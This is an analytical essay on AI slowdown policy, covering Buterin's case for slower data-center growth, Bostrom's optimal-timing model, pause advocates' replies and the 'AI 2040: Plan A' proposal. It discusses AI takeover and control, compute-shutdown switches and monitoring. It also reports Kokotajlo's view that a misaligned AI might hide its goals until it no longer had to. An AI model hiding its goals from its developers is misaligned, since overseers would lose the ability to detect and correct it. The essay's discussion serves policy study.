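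In April, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic and a leading advocate of developing AI as fast as possible. The host, a16z crypto, summarized Buterin's side as a call for "accelerating more carefully", which falls well short of a call to slow down.

He went further in November. On the 3rd, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and on 28 of them a "yes" meant limiting construction through a ban or moratorium, according to Frances (2026). Sanders then called for a national moratorium "now". On the 8th, Buterin wrote that he disagreed with the "strong emotional reaction" against the movement, and that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". He said he could make the case without any "doomer arguments", and gave three reasons:

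1. The delay is short. Thanks to better algorithms, existing data centers will be able to do in four years, "probably sooner", what bigger ones could have done in two.
2. The time is useful, because the world needs it to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats.
3. Science slows by much less than AI does, because many other things hold research back.

Buterin's position has changed less since December than the headlines suggest. He already liked slowing down, but in December he thought governments had a better option, and by November he was defending the slowdown on its own merits. The local votes probably helped persuade him. A movement that wins local elections can start limiting construction at once, whereas the hardware switch he proposed needs new chips and three international bodies. Local votes also fit d/acc, since hundreds of towns can each refuse a data center without anyone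 gaining control over AI. A national moratorium would need a federal rule, but if it applied to every company, it would still give officials less power than a licensing agency has.

### Is the delay really two years?

Buterin's first reason rests on a calculation that is easy to check. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows *g* times a year and algorithmic efficiency grows *a* times. Their combined effect grows *g* × *a* times a year. If compute stops growing, better methods have to supply the whole gain, so *t* years of ordinary progress take *T* years, where *a*^*T* = (*g* × *a*)^*t*. Solving for *T* gives:

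*T* = *t* (1 + ln *g* / ln *a*)

Compute for the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. With compute frozen, two years of ordinary progress would take about 4.9 years if efficiency triples each year, or 3.8 years if it grows sixfold. Buterin's estimate of four years is exactly right if efficiency grows fivefold, and his "probably sooner" requires faster growth. The usual estimates of efficiency growth run from 2 to 6 times a year, so he is relying on the upper end.

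Compute can still grow under a moratorium on construction, because owners can put newer chips in their existing buildings. The table's third column assumes, for illustration, that these upgrades multiply compute by 1.4 each year. The last column instead assumes that compute is frozen and that the shortage of compute slows the search for better methods by a third, so an improvement that used to take twelve months takes eighteen.

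| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute frozen | No new data centers, but better chips | Compute frozen and slower research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 7.4 years |
| 5 times | 4 years | 3.3 years | 6 years |
| 6 times | 3.8 years | 3.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 3.4 years | 3 years | 5.1 years |

So Buterin's estimate is somewhat low for a true freeze, but about right for a moratorium on data-center construction, even if efficiency only triples each year. Companies could also work around a real moratorium in other ways. A company that used a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could use half of them instead, which alone would replace a year of growth. Companies could also build abroad.

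The last column is the main reason to expect a longer delay. Researchers test new methods by training models, and a company short of chips has to choose between experiments and paying customers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that much of the past gain in efficiency depended on training at larger scale, so some future gains may not happen if training runs stop growing. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be. If it were as large as in the table, two years of progress would take six or seven years under a freeze, on the middle estimates, and Buterin could no longer call the delay short.

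Also, a short delay is beneficial only if a year of preparation is worth more than a year of AI progress, and in that case a longer one would be better. Otherwise, it is a small mistake. The first reason therefore works best as reassurance for people who reject the second. Buterin seems to use it this way, since he adds that even if he were wrong, the slowdown would be no worse than "10+ other political things".

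### What the extra time would be worth

Buterin wrote in November that "we need all the time we can get to better harden the world", and this second reason makes the slowdown a d/acc policy. Many defenses take years to put in place, however capable AI is. Builders have to install air filters one building at a time, and hospitals can't replace all their old software in a month. If the most capable models arrive three years later, more of this work will be finished by then.

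But slower data-center growth doesn't give the world more time against every attacker. Suppose efficiency triples each year, and a small group has a hundredth of the compute of today's largest training runs. In about 9.1 years, it could train a model as good as the one the leading companies would normally have in two. A freeze on the leaders' compute would delay them from two years to 4.9, but it wouldn't delay the small group unless it also slowed research. The leaders' head start would therefore shrink from 7.1 years to 4.2. That would leave less time for defenses that need the new AI itself, such as finding flaws in old software before attackers can.

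The loss matters less if attackers mostly use models that others have trained. Few criminals will train their own model when they can rent one, steal one or download an open-weight one, so they would have to wait for a leading company to build it. The freeze would delay the danger from these criminals by nearly three years. The second reason is therefore a stronger argument about the misuse of other people's models than about a small laboratory that trains its own.

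Slower growth would also delay the spread of Buterin's emergency switch to most of the world's machines. If compute doubles every year, the signers could stop 90 percent of it after 3.3 years. If it grows by only a factor of 1.4 a year, that takes 6.8 years. A slowdown would therefore have to delay superintelligence by about three and a half years just for the switch to cover the same share of compute when superintelligence arrives. Governments could avoid this problem by making owners retire old machines first.

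The third reason is that science would lose much less than a year for each year of delay in AI. In medicine, for example, an AI may design a drug in an afternoon, but patients still have to take it for months before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose that better AI would make science *s* times as fast, and that it arrives a year late. Science then falls behind by *s* − 1 years of progress at today's speed, which takes (*s* − 1) / *s* years to make up at the new speed. The delay sets science back by less than three months if AI makes science 30 percent faster, and by almost eleven months if AI makes it ten times as fast.

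Buterin's argument therefore holds for AI that moderately helps scientists, but not for AI that replaces them. People who expect a superintelligence to cure most diseases within a few years will think a year's delay would postpone those cures by almost a year. Buterin said he did not need "doomer arguments" about the dangers of superintelligence, but he has to use them to answer these people.

A freeze on construction would also hurt competition, which should concern Buterin more than most people. Companies that already own large data centers would keep them, newcomers couldn't build any, and the price of renting compute would probably rise. His distinction between giant clusters and consumer hardware protects hobbyists, but not a startup that wants to train a rival to the leading models. The effect resembles that of licensing, although nobody would choose the winners. Without new construction,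 though, the leaders' advantage would also stop growing, which may matter more to someone who fears that one company will pull far ahead.

### The case for speed

Some opponents of a pause think the harm from delay is enough reason to reject one. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z's crypto arm, took part in the April debate and recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", which appears on the page for a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). His firm invests in AI startups, so a delay could cost it money. Nick Bostrom, an unlikely ally given his work on dangerous inventions, has quantified the argument for speed.

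In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison. He grants that building it may kill everyone, but argues that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

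His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when 1,400 × (1 − *x*) is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

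These limits don't determine when to launch, because a safer launch may be possible later. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Launching now gives each person an 80 percent chance of surviving. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18 percent, but with 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying first. The chance of living through a successful launch is then 0.975 × 0.82, or about 80 percent, so waiting gains nothing. If the risk started at 50 percent, a similar calculation would give an optimal wait of about nine years.

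Bostrom also finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety work is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because they give less weight to the centuries of life a superintelligence might add. It is shorter for those who give priority to the people who are worst off.

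The constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates the harm of short delays. It implies about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the real number. The actual rate is about 0.76 percent, because most people are far from old age. At that rate, waiting a year in the example raises the chance of living through a successful launch from 80 to about 81.4 percent, and waiting several years would be worthwhile. Bostrom's argument against delays of decades still holds after this correction, but his simple model is a weak argument against the two- or three-year delay that Buterin has in mind.

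The larger dispute is about whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive now in his paper. If future generations also count, the loss from extinction is far greater than the lives of today's population, and a small reduction in the risk can justify a long wait. He notes that his 2003 work reached that conclusion. He also warns that the paper leaves out important factors, and he told a critic that he wouldn't necessarily endorse its viewpoint all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, older than most people, and so has more to gain from speed, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

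In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. In his model, a year of delay leads to about the same number of deaths whether it comes early or late, so its timing should depend on what people can do with the year. Alignment research may favor a late pause, for the same reason as under Plan C. But people can install air filters and repair software without a finished system, and they have to do so before somebody misuses one, which favors an early slowdown. Bostrom's plan, like Plan C, fails if the race is too close for the leader to stop.

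He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. By his figures, a permanent ban would be the worst kind of pause unless the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Slower data-center growth is unlikely to amount to a permanent ban. As long as research stays legal, better methods will eventually make up for the missing hardware, so even a moratorium that was never lifted would only postpone superintelligence. The policy is therefore safer for people who fear an endless ban, but inadequate for pause advocates who want to stop superintelligence until they know how to control it.

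## How do pause advocates answer, and can defensive technology replace a halt?

Pause advocates doubt that better defenses can make it safe for anyone to build a superintelligence, though they mostly don't object to defensive technologies such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. Buterin's 2023 essay pleased people on both sides of the AI debate. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him the following year, Rob Wiblin said the essay might be the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had shared with approval. Zvi Mowshowitz titled an issue of his newsletter, *AI #40*, "A Vision from Vitalik".

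### Would the defenses hold?

An air filter catches a new virus about as well as an old one, but it does nothing against an AI that takes over a power grid or persuades an army to change sides. Buterin told Wiblin that strong defenses in one area can compensate for an attacker's advantage in another. Cannons beat castles, for example, but he isn't sure that war as a whole now favors the attacker. That may be right about wars between states, which can lose a fortress and fight on. But an attacker trying to cause extinction has to succeed only once, and strong cybersecurity wouldn't stop a plague. If a superintelligence had ten independent ways to attack, and the defenses had a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, they would have only about a 60 percent chance of stopping all ten.

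Some attacks may also be easier to automate than the defenses against them. A developer can train an AI to manipulate people by measuring how often they act as intended, but training one to protect them requires someone to decide which changes of mind count as manipulation. One of Buterin's favorite defenses against misinformation is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree rate the correction as helpful. He likes it because nobody has to appoint a judge of the truth. But it works best on factual errors, such as a wrong death toll, and an AI might manipulate people without making any.

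Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, adds that people may not know they are under attack. His team at the AI Futures Project wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, which ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its goals until it no longer had to. In that case, its developers couldn't simply test for the problem and fix it. Buterin's optimism about technology in general rests on problems like smog and the hole in the ozone layer, which one generation of inventions caused and the next solved. Those problems took years to develop, and people survived them long enough to respond.

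Buterin accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that he puts some probability on superintelligence arriving in five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred, so he wants people to do useful work for each case. Better defenses might also raise how capable an AI would need to be to defeat humanity, which would give people more time to notice trouble. Nobody knows how much they would raise it, and a superintelligence might far exceed any level that air filters and secure software could set.

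### Could people keep up by merging with AI?

Buterin's longer-term answer is to make people more capable too. If superintelligence is going to run the world, he would rather it were human. He imagines moving gradually from better keyboard-and-mouse tools to eye tracking, brain scanning and brain-computer interfaces, and eventually to uploading human minds.

Wiblin suspects this is a false hope because dangerous AI may arrive within five or ten years, before the interfaces are ready. He also doubts that humans would contribute much to the combination. They might only slow the AI down, as a bird would slow down an aircraft built around it.

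Buterin replied that flight is easy to define, so engineers can work on it without knowing anything about society. Intelligence, he argued, may have evolved largely for politics, including deception and signaling, which people are already good at. He added that developers train AI on text and video that people made, so in a sense they are already building it around humans. This is a good argument that AI had something to learn from humans, but a weaker one that it will still need a human involved once it has learned it. Buterin also conceded that competition might eventually select against consciousness.

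According to Wiblin, Buterin's preferred ending, in which humans merge with AI, depends on whether governments could ban AI that has no human part. That would be at least as hard as enforcing a pause, and the ban would have to last at least until the hybrids could compete with such AI. So Buterin's preferred ending doesn't remove the need for a halt.

### Does the race already concentrate power?

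The second answer to d/acc is that people who fear concentrated power should want a pause, because the race is already concentrating it. Wiblin asked Buterin who would have the money to build the first greatly superhuman AI. It would probably be a large technology company or a government, and neither is likely to share it with everyone. Wiblin thought the Chinese government would by default keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it for social control.

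Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence could help a US president become a dictator in a way that nuclear missiles could not. A president could not easily win votes by threatening to bomb cities, but a superintelligence would be good at everything, including domestic politics. Kokotajlo also objects that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. A laboratory that has automated AI research can pull further ahead before the public has seen what its best systems can do.

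Buterin largely agrees. He told Wiblin that continuing on the current path and nationalizing AI both tend toward totalitarianism. He thinks people inside the industry resist this conclusion because they would rather believe that the danger is somebody else's AI than their own. OpenAI's founders, for instance, wanted to keep the future of AI out of Google's hands. Buterin hopes that a large brain-computer interface industry would have the money and the motive to argue against AI that is separate from humans. That seems a slow and uncertain way to restrain companies that are racing now.

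A halt that binds everyone would be a more direct remedy, and this is probably the strongest point pause advocates have against d/acc. But it depends heavily on including everyone, because a halt that missed one capable country would give that country the lead.

### Time, and what people do with it

Pause advocates' third argument is that defenses take time to build, so anyone who wants them should also want a slowdown. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. That would leave about two years to refit the world's buildings and replace its insecure software.

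Buterin now accepts this, as his defense of slower data-center growth shows. Bitcoinist quotes him as writing in January 2025 that people "can't just accelerate the good". Later that year, in his response to *AI 2027*, he concluded that slowing down would still make the world safer.

Buterin also reasonably asks pause advocates what the extra time would be for. After Covid, people had time to prepare for the next pandemic, and most agreed in principle that clean indoor air was important. Yet Buterin complained in 2024 that governments still weren't building many basic protections, even though these required no authoritarianism and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most. Highly successful vaccine programs had also stalled. A pause would give people more time, but it would help defense only if somebody also funded the work.

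Pause advocates want the time mainly for alignment. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take more than three months and probably more than a year. Researchers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, abandon a design and start a training run again. Making each model safe may also take extra time and compute. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. A billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people might finish in a few years, but somebody would first have to make them trustworthy.

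### Who would stop the worst actor?

Without any central authority, there may be nobody who can stop the most reckless AI developer. Buterin stated this argument fairly to Wiblin. In his version, when fewer parties control AI, someone can shut it down when necessary, and companies and countries don't push one another to take bigger risks.

Wiblin, who isn't campaigning for a pause, told Buterin he felt unable to name a policy that would improve safety and also satisfy people who trust no authority. He asked whether somebody could design an organization such people would hate less. Buterin called this "a challenging one" and had only partial suggestions, including that governments could learn to evaluate AI now and wait to act until a critical moment. He thought Britain was doing this, and that a government that acted too early would make enemies and seem to have raised a false alarm. He admitted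 that nobody knows whether there will be a clear warning.

He also wants any safety regime to do as little as possible. The United Nations won wide acceptance partly because it was weak, and he thinks it would have attracted fewer members if it had tried to settle every human rights dispute. A regime that left consumer hardware alone might similarly win over some people who care about running open models at home.

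Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates, goes much further on enforcement. He defends an international treaty, adopted by democratic vote, that its members would enforce with airstrikes as a last resort. He denies that this is a call for violence, since governments already back many laws with force. A d/acc supporter can still ask who decides that a violation has happened, which matters a great deal when the penalty could be an airstrike.

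Buterin gave his best reply to Wiblin the year after their interview, when he proposed an emergency cut in computing power. The cut could stop the worst actor without anyone having to choose a target, unless that actor had built chips without the switch that makes the cut possible. Against such an actor, d/acc has no substitute for inspections and governments willing to act on the results.

### AI 2040: Plan A

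Kokotajlo's team tried to address both sets of fears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, and it is the fullest description of the "Plan A" in the current debate. Axios reports that the plan involves several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely".

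Kokotajlo summarizes it in four principles. Developers should slow down enough to avoid an explosion of AI-driven research. They should publish everything about how they train their models but keep the weights and customer conversations private. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up. And if the deal fails, everyone should return to roughly where they were before it.

Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, without a global regulator. The plan's researchers estimate that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare to one another. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. Kokotajlo expects the work to resemble cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union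 during the Second World War, when hundreds of officials were in constant contact while the two countries kept spying on each other.

Life would still change quickly under this slowdown. Governments would hold economic growth to one doubling a year by limiting compute and letting companies trade permits for it. In the mid-2030s, developers would stop at AI that outperforms the best human experts. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work, and the rest would live well on a dividend. Developers would go on to superintelligence only if they had solved alignment. Otherwise, the halt could continue indefinitely.

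Plan A does well on the d/acc test of having no favored builder, and much better than MAGIC or Plan C, because no single company or country gets to finish first and publication lets those behind catch up. But the agreement would leave out most of the world, even though it would eventually include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. Ordinary people would use AI as customers of companies that kept the weights, and the governments that issued compute permits could decide how fast everyone else grew.

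Publishing better training methods, which Plan A would require and MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit, would also help secret projects. Kokotajlo's team replies that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, which is convincing as long as the open ones are advancing. During a halt, however, a secret project could catch up. If it had a hundredth of their compute and methods still tripled in efficiency each year, it would make up the difference in about 4.2 years, roughly the length of the halt in the scenario. Inspectors would have several years to find the project, but they would have to find it before it caught up.

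The other d/acc test is whether there is a way out of the deal. If it collapsed after years of construction, Kokotajlo expects that companies could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He therefore wants the data centers built since the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses. This would be easy to accept in the first year but harder later. If compute doubled annually, more than 99 percent of it would be new after seven years, and by then the new data centers would be doing most of the country's work. A government that left the deal to race would also have strong reason to spare its own data centers, so the other side would need some means of destroying them.

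Citizens also need a way out, and Plan A is better than a world government here because voters could replace their own regulator without asking anyone abroad. But by Buterin's reasoning, a government is harder to restrain when it needs little from its people, 92 percent of whom would have no job. Kokotajlo's protections are competition between many similar products and public knowledge of the values that companies put into their AIs, which he compares to ingredient labels on food. These may not help people whose government has turned its AIs against them.

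Plan A therefore passes the first test fairly well and the second only in part. Its researchers give a deal like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress largely follows American progress. One measure on his list would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research. A company that now splits its compute evenly would have to cut its research compute by 60 percent. D/acc supporters could like this rule because it would slow the AI race without officials deciding who may take part.

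### Many AIs instead of one

Ramez Naam rejects the idea that safety requires controlling who builds AI. He contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people reach superintelligence first and build one system that protects everybody, with a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has powerful AI and these systems keep one another in check.

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He cites a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to control the presses. Naam says the Pope was right to fear for the Church, which Luther soon used the presses to attack, but not for the world. He expects break-ins to get worse at first because attackers adapt faster, but he expects software defense to win in the long run if defenders everywhere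 can get good tools. He also notes that many current attackers trick closed commercial models into helping them instead of using open-weight ones, so keeping weights secret does not guarantee safety.

Naam doesn't think the AI business tends toward monopoly, because customers can switch from one model to another at almost no cost. That may well be true of today's market. But a company that used its best AI mainly to build a better one wouldn't lose its lead when customers left, unless it needed their money.

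Buterin worries about this. He told Wiblin that a world of many AIs is much healthier than a single one according to every political theory based on human history, but that it could easily be unstable. The leader stays ahead by the same ratio if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, but the ratio widens if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable. Suppose an AI's rate of growth is proportional to the square of its capability, and one AI starts 10 percent ahead of another. When the second has doubled its capability, the first is 22 percent ahead. When the second has grown tenfold, the first is eleven times as capable. A sudden discovery could also widen the gap in one step, and the winner could then make all the remaining discoveries before anyone else.

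Shapira (2026) doubts that a balance would help even if it lasted. At a conference in Berkeley in June, he argued that even with aligned superintelligence "the equilibrium is lethal". If he is right, neither Naam's many AIs nor a single trustworthy one would be enough.

Naam's exception for a model that could by itself pose a material risk of extinction is fair, but people may not recognize such a model in time. Only a disaster could prove the danger directly. Until then, people have to rely on arguments and on incidents such as the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents, which Naam and the pause advocates can interpret differently.

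### What separates the camps

The camps differ in practice first over how likely it is that a single AI could end humanity. Shapira, who has had Buterin on his show, asks guests why their estimate of doom isn't at least 50 percent, like his. Buterin's was 8 or 9 percent in 2024, slightly lower than the year before. He lowered it partly because he thought AI had improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the previous one, a reason that later progress has weakened.

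Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and his figures imply that Plan A would cut that risk by about 70 percent. The table applies the same percentage cut to each person's estimate, although the estimates aren't all for exactly the same disaster.

| Who | Estimated risk on the current path | Risk removed by a 70 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin, 2024 | 8 to 9% | About 6 points |
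| Wiblin, 2024 | About 10% | About 7 points |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | More than 50% | More than 35 points |
| Shapira | 50% or more | At least 35 points |

Suppose the agreement would raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by 8 percentage points, and someone considers permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction. That person should still want the agreement if they accept Kokotajlo's estimate, but should narrowly reject it if they accept Buterin's. Wiblin calls a risk of around 10 percent almost "maximally inconvenient". He would want to speed up if the risk were one in a thousand and would want a massive change of course if it were one in two, but in between it isn't obvious what to do. Buterin compares a risk of this size to Covid, which was bad enough to frighten people but not bad enough to make everyone agree on a response.

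The 8 points depend on how much people trust institutions, which is the other big difference. Wiblin tends to view authority optimistically, which he attributes to growing up in Australia with a fairly benevolent government and kind parents and teachers. Buterin replied that he is from "Mother Russia". Naam left Egypt at three and heard his family's stories about a dictatorship that lied to its citizens. These backgrounds help explain what each of them fears most, but they don't settle how an AI inspectorate would behave.

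Buterin suggested to Wiblin that people on both sides want bright lines, some to keep AI from destroying humanity and others to keep the safety regime from growing until it enforces a single faction's politics. He thinks the world was lucky with nuclear weapons, because inspectors could be very intrusive while looking only for bombs. The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on training compute, but somebody would have to decide on a new limit every few years as methods improved.
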